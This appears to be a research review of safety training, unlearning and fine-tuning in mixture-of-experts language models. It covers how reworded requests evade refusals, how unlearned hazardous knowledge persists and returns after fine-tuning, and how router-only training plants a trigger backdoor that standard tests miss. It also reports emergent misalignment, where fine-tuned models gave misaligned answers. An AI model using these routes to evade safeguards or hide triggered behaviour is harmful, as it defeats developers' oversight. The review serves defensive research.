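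The control is imperfect because restoring the routing disturbed the RASA model less than the fully fine-tuned one. Full fine-tuning had moved the routing distribution five to nine times as far as RASA had, measured by KL divergence. A closer control would force equally large but arbitrary routing changes on the fully fine-tuned model.

The rates of 0.54 to 0.61 are still above the original model's, so restoring the routes did not undo all of the training's gains. The paper attributes the remaining gain to partial repair of the experts. That is probably part of the explanation, but full fine-tuning also changed the attention parameters, and the model still used the new routing while writing its answers. The remaining gain therefore doesn't measure how much the experts changed.

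After full fine-tuning, the requests still reached the experts that RASA had identified, only 15% to 18% less often, so it would also be too strong to say that they "bypassed" the responsible experts. A fairly small shift in routing evidently had a large effect.

The fully fine-tuned model was also a poor example of safety training. By the paper's figures, its OLMoE versions refused 72% to 100% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 17% for the original model and 12% to 24% for RASA. Developers normally include ordinary requests in safety training to prevent this. Whether a model fine-tuned on a more balanced mix would depend as much on rerouting is untested.

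### Putting experts back and transplanting them

RASA finds the responsible experts by comparing two versions of the same request, a plain one that the model refuses and a reworded one that it answers. For each expert, it calculates

Δ = (how often the reworded version selects it) − (how often the plain version selects it)

It trains the experts with the largest Δ (10% to 15% of each layer, according to the paper) to produce refusals. It then freezes the experts and trains the router so that reworded requests follow routes similar to those of the plain ones. It alternates these two phases for three rounds.

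The researchers tested whether they had selected the right experts by swapping experts between models. Restoring the original versions of the selected experts in the RASA model reduced its rate of harmless answers from 1.00 to 0.31, while restoring the same number of random experts reduced it only to 0.92. Putting the repaired experts into the original model raised that model's rate from 0.10 to 0.74.

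The comparison with random experts is less informative than it looks because RASA trains only selected experts. Most of the randomly chosen ones were probably unchanged, so restoring them would have no effect. The other two results are more useful because they separate the effect of the experts from that of the router. The repaired experts produced most of the improvement without the retrained router, the retrained router produced little without the repaired experts, and neither reached 1.00 alone.

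It is also unclear how selective the method was in OLMoE. The paper reports that 234 to 265 experts were selected at some point in training, with 86% to 96% of them in the first four layers. Those layers have 256 experts in total, so RASA must have trained at least roughly 80% of them. This conflicts with the description of 10% to 15% per layer and makes the method look more like retraining the early layers than repairing a few faulty experts.

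Training the same number of randomly chosen experts also produced high rates of harmless answers on the trained type of request. The paper treats this as further evidence of rerouting. Another explanation is that almost any set of experts can learn to trigger refusals. This would also explain why these models refused many more harmless requests. Restoring the original routes in these models would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper does not report that test.

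### Knowledge that unlearning leaves in place

Zhuang and colleagues were the first to describe rerouting in unlearning. During gradient ascent, the model sent the hazardous text to fewer and fewer of its original experts, even when the routers were frozen. When a token moves to a different expert, the original expert gets no gradient from it and can retain the hazardous knowledge. The replacement is trained on the token instead, even if that expert has nothing to do with the topic.

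General ability fell just as far when they trained only the routers and left every expert intact, so this damage to unrelated experts, which they blame for the loss, cannot be the only cause. Sending ordinary text to the wrong experts must also do considerable harm.

Zhu and colleagues used four methods to remove knowledge of cybersecurity attacks from Qwen3-30B-A3B. RMU, which pushes hidden states towards a random direction, gave the Jaccard similarity of 0.43 reported earlier for the routing of retained text. Two other methods gave 0.42 and 0.45. Gradient difference, which raises the loss on forgotten text and lowers it on retained text, gave 0.21, which means that a token keeps fewer than three of its eight experts per layer on average. General accuracy fell from about 0.70 to 0.32 with gradient difference and to between 0.35 and 0.48 with the other three methods.

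One test of whether a model unlearned with RMU still had the hazardous knowledge was to make it use its original routes on questions whose routes had changed.

| Version of RMU | Accuracy, own routes | Accuracy, original routes |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint on routing | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| SEUF | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Router updates constrained | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Any damage from forcing the model to use its old routes should push accuracy towards chance (0.25), so damage cannot easily explain the rise to 0.37. In this respect, the test is more convincing than the refusal test. Some of the supposedly forgotten knowledge was still in the weights, but the new routing had kept the model from using it.

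The size of that part is unknown, because Zhu and colleagues don't report the model's accuracy before unlearning. If the model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, an accuracy of 0.37 means it knows about 16% of the answers.

### Constraining the router

Zhu and colleagues' method, GRIP, restricts how unlearning may change the router. For each expert, it compares the proposed update u to the expert's router row with the hidden states h of retained text:

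u · h = 0, if the token already selects the expert

u · h ≤ τ, if it does not

Here τ is the expert's own selection margin for that token. The equality keeps the scores of selected experts constant, while the inequality lets the other scores change as long as those experts stay unselected. Expert parameters can change freely.

Suppose the toy token with h = (1, 2) is retained text, and training proposes adding (−0.10, −0.05) to expert 2's router row. Expert 2's score would fall from 1.0 to 0.8, equal to expert 3's. GRIP removes the part of the update that lies along h, which leaves (−0.06, 0.03) and keeps the score at 1.0. For a token with hidden state (2, −1) in the text to be forgotten, the original and corrected updates both lower expert 2's score by 0.15. The constraint therefore protects the routing of retained text, but it prevents the rerouting of unwanted text only where the two have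 similar hidden states.

With all four unlearning methods, the constraint raised routing similarity to at least 0.94 and general accuracy to between 0.51 and 0.65. Accuracy on hazardous questions stayed close to chance with three of the methods and was 0.29 with the fourth. The forced-route test gave 0.27 instead of 0.37. This was three points higher than with the model's own routes, a difference the paper describes as within noise.

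It is unclear why the constraint preserved routing better than freezing the router did. A frozen router satisfies the constraint perfectly, yet its routing similarity still fell to 0.57 because the hidden states drifted. The constraint does not correct for that drift either, so by itself it should not do better than freezing. Something else in the constrained runs must have kept the hidden states steadier or compensated for their drift, but the paper does not identify it.

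Enforcing the constraint on every retained token would take too much computation, so GRIP checks small batches and corrects violations approximately. Training still takes 1.71 times as long, compared with 1.67 times for a simpler rule that held all the experts' scores constant on retained text. The simpler rule preserved general accuracy slightly better, at 0.68, but left accuracy on hazardous material at 0.38.

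The lower-compute alternative, described earlier, recalculates the router after unconstrained unlearning. It takes 1.21 times as long and gave a hazardous accuracy of 0.28. Zhu and colleagues did not report the forced-route test for this method. The test matters more here because the experts trained while tokens could move between them, so they may have kept as much hidden knowledge as in the unconstrained model.

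### Choosing which experts to unlearn

SEUF was an earlier attempt to prevent rerouting. It finds the expert with the highest average router score on the text to be forgotten, then trains only that expert and its router row, with a penalty that keeps the router selecting it. Its main form changes only 0.06% of the model's parameters. This avoids directly damaging the other experts, but they also keep any hazardous knowledge they had, which may be why hazardous accuracy rose to 0.33 under the original routes.

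Zhu and colleagues separated the effect of the penalty from that of the number of experts trained. With SEUF's penalty, extending the training to all selected experts reduced the recovery under original routes only from 8 points to 7 and lowered general accuracy from 0.58 to 0.47. With their stricter constraint, the same extension reduced the recovery from 7 points to 3 and raised general accuracy from 0.60 to 0.65. Training more experts seems to help only when the router keeps sending them the same tokens.

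*Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related imbalance, in how forgotten and retained text are routed. Unlearning usually combines a loss that worsens the model's performance on the text to be forgotten with one that protects its performance on retained text. If the router sends an expert 40% of the forgotten tokens but only 4% of the retained tokens, the share of tokens through which the damaging loss affects that expert is ten times the share for the protecting loss. Giving the protecting loss more weight across the whole model would also restrain experts that don't need it.

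The TRACE method trains only the experts that the router selects unusually often for the text to be forgotten. It then gives more weight to retained tokens that reach those experts, so that the tokens more exposed to the changes get more protection. On a benchmark based on the Harry Potter books, the reweighting added 5% to the training time. The next table shows results on hazardous knowledge, averaged over cybersecurity and biology, and on MMLU.

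| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE: hazardous | Qwen1.5-MoE: general | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: hazardous | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Gradient difference | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| SEUF | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| TRACE, selected experts only | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| TRACE, with reweighting | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.55 |

Nearly all of the gain in general ability came from limiting which experts could train; reweighting added one or two points. Reweighting helped more on the Harry Potter benchmark, where accuracy on retained material rose from 55 to 66. The original model scored 62, so the model probably learned some of the retained text during unlearning.

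TRACE freezes the routers, but changes in the hidden states can still send tokens to different experts. Xie and colleagues do not report accuracy with tokens sent along their original routes, so low scores on hazardous questions could mean that the knowledge was erased, hidden or both.

### Deleting the experts that hold the knowledge

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) present REX, a method that deliberately reroutes hazardous text to new experts and then deletes them. REX adds eight experts to every layer, copied from those the router selects much more often for hazardous text than for general text, and weakens the originals by scaling them down. In training, hazardous text updates only the new experts, while general text runs only through the original ones. Extra losses train the router to keep the two kinds of text apart. After training, the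 developer deletes the new experts and their router rows, then applies a light round of RMU to clean up what remains.

The researchers tested biological knowledge in three models, then retested it after ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of instructions, from which they had removed the life-science material. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Hazardous accuracy (%) | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 26B-A4B |
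|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| New experts deleted, then clean-up | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Clean-up of the original model only | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| *After ordinary fine-tuning:* | | | |
| Clean-up of the original model only | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| New experts deleted, then clean-up | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Same, but fine-tuned with the new experts attached and then deleted again | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

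Deletion alone left most of the knowledge intact, so the original experts and other parameters must still have contained it. Reattaching the new experts to the cleaned Qwen3.5 model raised its accuracy from 32.4% to 80.8%, which confirms that the new experts contained the knowledge too. This does not show that the knowledge had moved into them, because they were also trained on hazardous text.

The fine-tuning results are stronger evidence for deletion. In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning the cleaned model returned accuracy almost exactly to its level after deletion alone, so it had in effect undone the clean-up but not the deletion. Gemma 4's accuracy ended well below that level.

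The lowest figures after fine-tuning depend on having the new experts attached during training, because these can absorb hazardous material before the developer deletes them again. Someone who downloads the public model does not have those experts, so 55.7% to 64.6% is the more relevant result for their fine-tuning.

The method also costs some general ability. MMLU scores fell by 4 to 6 points after deletion and clean-up, mostly in biology and health.

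### Do dense models hide knowledge too?

A dense model has no experts to reroute between, but it can also stop using knowledge without losing it. As in the earlier example of an expert with a single neuron, a shift in the hidden state can stop neurons from activating even though their weights are unchanged. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that hidden knowledge is a known problem in dense models. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on unrelated data brought back knowledge that standard unlearning methods had seemed to remove.

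There is some evidence that the problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models. Zhuang and colleagues applied the same four unlearning methods to two mixture-of-experts and two dense models, and the mixture-of-experts models usually lost more general ability. When Zhu and colleagues asked hazardous questions in other forms after unlearning, accuracy rose by 11.5 points in their unconstrained mixture-of-experts model and by 2.5 points in a dense one. But the models in these comparisons also differed in training, so the architecture may not be the cause. A fairer test would compare a dense and a mixture-of-experts model trained on the same data.

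Mixture-of-experts models do have one practical advantage, since their routes are simple lists of experts that a developer can record and replay. Silenced neurons in a dense model are harder to find because there is no comparable list.

Shared experts might also limit rerouting, since every token passes through them. Most of the evidence from restored routes comes from OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which have no shared experts, so the results may differ for DeepSeek's models, which have them.

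### What to measure besides outputs

A developer can separate rerouting from rewriting by combining old and new weights with old and new routes. For request type B in the safety study, three of the four combinations have results:

| Share of harmless answers | Original routes | Fine-tuned routes |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.10 | Not reported |
| Fine-tuned weights | 0.54 | 1.00 |

Testing the new routes with the original experts and attention parameters would show how much rerouting achieves on its own. Sakthivel and colleagues ran this kind of test on a model with rounded weights, but the safety and unlearning studies here did not.

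The replay should cover the answer as well as the request. The developer can run the original model alongside the fine-tuned one on the same text and copy the original's choice of experts for each new token. To check the software, the developer can replay the original model's routes in the original model, which should leave its output unchanged. Running the test on ordinary questions shows how much damage the forced routes do by themselves. The developer should count nonsensical answers separately, because a judge may class them as harmless.

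Top-k overlap between the original and fine-tuned models shows how much routing there is to restore, and the developer should measure it separately for unwanted and ordinary inputs. If the overlap is already high, there are few routes to restore, so a small effect from restoring them is not very informative. It is then more useful to measure how much the weights have changed in the experts that unwanted inputs used before fine-tuning, and to test the effect of restoring those experts' original weights.

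For unlearning, the developer should also repeat the knowledge test after ordinary fine-tuning, because restoring routes can't detect every kind of hidden knowledge. The RMU clean-up in Jin and colleagues' study left the routers frozen and changed only experts in a few early layers. It lowered the original Qwen3.5 model's accuracy on hazardous questions to 41.6%, but fine-tuning without any life-science material raised that accuracy back to 78.8%.

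## How narrow fine-tuning can weaken earlier safety training

Fine-tuning a model to summarise conversations or write database queries often weakens its refusals of harmful requests, even when the company training it wants them to stay the same. In a mixture-of-experts model, one possible reason is that fine-tuning changes which experts process those requests.

### Drift on harmful requests

In *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) proposed that fine-tuning could make a model less safe by leading the router to select certain experts less often. They based this on earlier findings that safety-trained models send harmful requests to these experts, and that switching them off makes the models much less safe even though no weights change.

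They measured drift as the KL divergence between the router's softmax outputs before and after fine-tuning, at the last token of a harmful request. As noted earlier, this measure is a poor guide to how many experts have changed.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on two datasets. The harmless one had 5,500 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers. The partly harmful one combined 5,000 conversation summaries with 500 harmful examples, about 9% of the total. During training, they gave each model a standard set of harmful requests and used a classifier to count the unsafe answers.

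Drift grew throughout training on both datasets. Even the harmless data made the models noticeably less safe, though the harmful examples had a much larger effect on both drift and safety. In all three models, drift correlated strongly with the share of unsafe answers.

This correlation is only weak evidence that drift causes unsafe answers. The measurements come from successive points in the same training runs, and anything that grows steadily during training, such as the total change in the weights, would also correlate with a rising share of unsafe answers. The result with the harmless dataset shows that drift doesn't require harmful examples, but that dataset was broad, so the result is weaker evidence about narrow data.

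### Pulling harmful requests back to their old routes

Kim and colleagues' remedy, SafeMoE, adds a penalty on drift. Before fine-tuning, it records the original model's router scores z₀ on 100 harmful requests. It then trains the model to reproduce them:

L_reg = average of KL(softmax(z₀/τ) ‖ softmax(z/τ)) over the requests and layers

Here z denotes the current scores and τ is a temperature. A lower temperature makes the penalty depend more on the top-ranked experts. In the four-expert layer used earlier, lowering τ from 1 to 0.5 raises expert 1's probability from 0.58 to 0.81 and cuts expert 4's from 0.03 to 0.002.

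SafeMoE fine-tunes normally for one pass through the data, then makes a short pass through the harmful requests using only the penalty. This takes less computation than applying the penalty at every update, and adds about 2% to the training time.

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received unsafe answers. The summary and database datasets each contained 500 harmful examples among 5,500, while the last two models trained on 500 harmful examples alone.

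| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | With SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | Summaries | 0 | 62 | 5 |
| OLMoE | Database queries | 0 | 64 | 17 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Summaries | 3 | 49 | 0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Database queries | 3 | 37 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Summaries | 0 | 70 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Database queries | 0 | 72 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Harmful only | 2 | 84 | 7 |
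| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Harmful only | 1 | 67 | 4 |

SafeMoE's penalty hardly affected what the models learned. OLMoE scored 48.9 on summaries with SafeMoE and 49.3 without it. DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen1.5-MoE also lost much of their safety under ordinary fine-tuning, although both have shared experts.

Adding harmful requests paired with safe answers to the training data left 46% of OLMoE's answers unsafe after training on summaries. SafeMoE also did better than this method, so its benefit probably involves more than exposure to harmful requests during training. However, *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* later found that SafeMoE gave little protection against prompts designed to evade refusals.

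### Routes or hidden states?

Kim and colleagues conclude that routing is central to the safety of these models, but their main experiments cannot separate routing from other changes. They attached LoRA adapters only to the attention layers, leaving every router and expert frozen, and OLMoE still went from 0% to 62% unsafe answers. All the routing drift therefore came from W Δh, the effect of changed hidden states passing through unchanged routers.

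With the routers frozen, the penalty too can only work by changing the hidden states, so it trains the attention adapters until harmful requests again produce roughly the old router scores. In OLMoE, each router turns a hidden state of 2,048 numbers into 64 scores, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output. Matching the old output exactly would therefore fix 63 directions of the hidden state in each of the 16 layers and leave the rest free. But the simplest way for a small adapter to satisfy the penalty may be to undo most of its effect on harmful requests. Refusals could then return because the hidden states again carry the information that triggers refusal, regardless of which experts process those states.

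The researchers also tested training all of OLMoE's parameters. Unsafe answers rose to 58% without SafeMoE and only to 2% with it. They take this as more evidence for the role of routing, because the experts had also trained on harmful examples. But the penalty could also change every parameter that affects the hidden states, so this test has the same ambiguity.

Drift was largest in the later layers, and penalising only the second half of OLMoE's layers worked about as well as penalising all of them. But a penalty on a late router also trains the attention adapters in all the layers before it, so this result doesn't show that safety depends mainly on late experts. The experts RASA selected, by contrast, were almost all in the first four layers.

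Each run made three passes through the data, and the schedule seems to put the last penalty pass right after the last fine-tuning update. The models were therefore probably tested just after the penalty had repaired them, so their low rates of unsafe answers don't show that it kept them safe throughout training.

Restoring the original routes, the test used earlier to detect rerouting, would be especially informative here because the experts are unchanged. If the fine-tuned model refused again with its old routes, routing would be an important cause of the lost refusals. Another control would hold 63 random directions of each hidden state fixed instead of the ones the router uses. If that protected refusals equally well, preserving the routes would not explain the protection. Kim and colleagues report neither test.

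### Dense models lose safety too

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals in dense models, which have no routers, and this sometimes happens even when the data is harmless. Routing drift therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though it could make the problem worse in mixture-of-experts models.

*When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared four dense models with mixture-of-experts models from the same developers. It measured how often each model gave a harmful answer to a harmful request before and after fine-tuning on mathematics. The table shows the change in that rate, in percentage points, after training on ordinary school mathematics and after training on longer solutions that another model had rewritten to include reasoning shortcuts, such as accepting a first guess without checking it.

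| Dense model / mixture-of-experts model | School mathematics: dense | School mathematics: mixture of experts | Shortcut solutions: dense | Shortcut solutions: mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B / Qwen3-30B-A3B | +8.7 | −0.1 | +22.2 | +21.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini / Phi-3.5-MoE | +5.8 | +0.7 | +21.3 | +5.7 |
| Mistral-7B / Mixtral-8x7B | +11.3 | +14.2 | +7.7 | +36.0 |
| OLMo2-1B / OLMoE | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +4.6 |
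| Average | +6.5 | +3.6 | +12.9 | +16.8 |

The researchers conclude that mixture-of-experts models are less vulnerable. On average, this holds for the school mathematics dataset but reverses for the shortcut solutions dataset, mainly because of Mixtral. Without the Mistral pair, the mixture-of-experts models are less vulnerable on average on both datasets. The models in each pair also differ in size and training, so the architecture may not explain the difference in vulnerability.

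Training on narrow text did not always weaken refusals in this study. Training on the reasoning raised the rate of harmful answers by 5.27 points, but the rate hardly changed (−0.05 points) when the models trained on the same kind of questions and only had to copy information from them. The effect evidently depends on what the model learns to do with the text as well as which experts the text reaches.

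The same researchers also found that some attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, support refusals in the dense model Qwen3-4B. Removing these heads weakened the model's internal refusal signal more than removing random heads. If mixture-of-experts models have similar heads, the attention adapters in Kim and colleagues' experiments could have damaged refusals directly, with routing drift as a side effect.

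### Broad bad behaviour from narrow bad examples

In the SafeMoE tests, the harmful examples directly taught the models to answer harmful requests. Emergent misalignment is a less direct effect, in which a model learns broad bad behaviour from narrow bad examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, where a model fine-tuned to write insecure code praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, although its training data contained neither.

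Mixture-of-experts models can show this effect. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, fine-tuned five models on insecure code and asked them eight open-ended questions, such as what they would wish for. The mixture-of-experts model, gpt-oss-20b, gave 81 misaligned answers, compared with 11 after training on secure code and none before fine-tuning. Of the four dense models, only the smallest, Gemma 2 2B, gave more (97). Llama 3.1 8B gave 35 and Gemma 2 27B gave 6.

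Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code, then on up to about 43,000 ordinary helpful conversations. The second round of training reduced misaligned answers to plain questions, but the model still gave misaligned answers when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the insecure-code data.

*Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models* compares Mixtral-8x7B, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B after training on insecure code and unsafe medical advice. It reports less misalignment in sparser models, which use a smaller share of their experts for each token (25% in Mixtral, 12.5% in gpt-oss and 6.3% in Qwen3). Three models would fall in this order by chance one time in six, and these come from different developers, so something other than sparsity could explain the result. Mixtral, the least sparse, was also the most affected mixture-of-experts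 model in Yan and colleagues' comparison. But on school mathematics, the most affected dense model was Mistral-7B, from the same developer, so the developer's safety training may matter more than sparsity.

### Three possible causes

These results do not link emergent misalignment to particular experts or routers. *Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models* comes closest because it also fine-tunes specific experts on the harmful data, but its abstract reports a finding only about sparsity. At least three explanations are possible, and more than one could be true.

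One possibility is that the change lies in parts of the model that process every token, such as attention. Experiments on dense models support this. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. In each version, they replaced the outputs of five attention heads with those from the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 39% to 23% for medicine, from 51% to 13% for finance and from 42% to 11% for sports. Replacing random heads had much less effect. Three of the five heads were the same in every version. The final test used only nine prompts, but it shows that a few shared attention heads can account for much of the misalignment.

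*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also points to shared parameters. Before fine-tuning, the researchers removed parameters they had linked to one kind of harmful advice. This reduced emergent misalignment even when the fine-tuning data came from a different domain.

Minegishi and colleagues offer a reason why harm might spread through shared parts. They treat a hidden state as a sum of many directions, each representing a feature of the text, such as insecure code or abusive language. These directions overlap, so strengthening one by an amount α also strengthens another in proportion to how closely they align:

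change in feature j ≈ α (dⱼ · d)

Here d is the direction for insecure code and dⱼ the direction for feature j. In gpt-oss-20b, insecure-code features had an average similarity of 0.168 to toxic ones, compared with 0.076 for secure-code features. Llama 3.1 had a higher similarity for insecure code, 0.303, but gave fewer than half as many misaligned answers as gpt-oss-20b. Overlap alone does not explain why gpt-oss-20b was affected so strongly.

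A second explanation is that the misalignment lies in the experts that were busiest on the fine-tuning data. It would then appear mainly on prompts that use those experts, and might spread less in sparser models. The third is that fine-tuning sends ordinary prompts away from experts that used to help produce safe answers. Each explanation predicts different results:

| Test | Change in shared parts | Change in busy experts | Rerouting |
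|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune only the attention parts | Misalignment appears | Little misalignment | Misalignment appears if hidden states shift the routes |
| Restore the original routes | Little effect | Little effect | Misalignment falls |
| Restore the original versions of the busiest experts | Little effect | Misalignment falls | Little effect |

The SafeMoE experiments amount to the first test for ordinary loss of safety. Training only the attention parts was enough to cause this loss, so changes to the experts were not necessary. No one has tested whether the same is true of emergent misalignment in these models.

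DeepSeek-V3.1 misbehaves mostly on prompts that resemble its training data. Routing through the busy experts could explain this, since similar prompts tend to reach the same experts, but dense models have no routing and behave in a similar way. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* reports that three dense models confined their misalignment to prompts with a trigger, even though they were trained only on harmful examples.

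Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found a more gradual version of this pattern in six dense models. They measured how far each of 822 prompts was from the average training prompt in the original model's hidden states. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. They averaged up to 20 prompts at a time and used the best layer for each model, so single prompts would be harder to predict. Still, a mixture-of-experts model would need to show a stronger pattern than this to provide evidence that experts play a role.

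### Why untouched experts are not enough

A fine-tune on code may affect other subjects even if they use other experts. In the SafeMoE results, refusals failed even though every expert kept its original parameters. As explained earlier, an unchanged expert can have a different effect when its input or gate weight changes.

Experts are also not separated enough by subject to protect other subjects from narrow fine-tuning, even if the attention weights and routers stay the same. Suppose fine-tuning changes a quarter of OLMoE's experts in each layer, and text on another subject makes only 5% of its expert selections from that quarter. Each token selects 8 experts in each of 16 layers, or 128 in total. If these selections were independent, a token's chance of avoiding every changed expert would be 0.95¹²⁸, or about 0.14%. If the share were 1% instead of 5%, the chance would be about 28%. One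 changed expert may have little effect on a token, but the change can spread to later layers and other tokens, just as a swap of experts can.

Training the router can also make a model behave in unwanted ways without changing its experts. *Routing-Mediated Structural Pseudo-Alignment in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* reports training only OLMoE's routers, with all the experts frozen, on data that paired a trigger with an unwanted response. The model learned to give that response when the trigger was present, but its accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed the same. Switching off the experts most associated with the trigger removed most of the effect, even though training had not changed them. Neither tests on ordinary inputs nor a comparison of the experts' weights before and after training would have revealed the problem.
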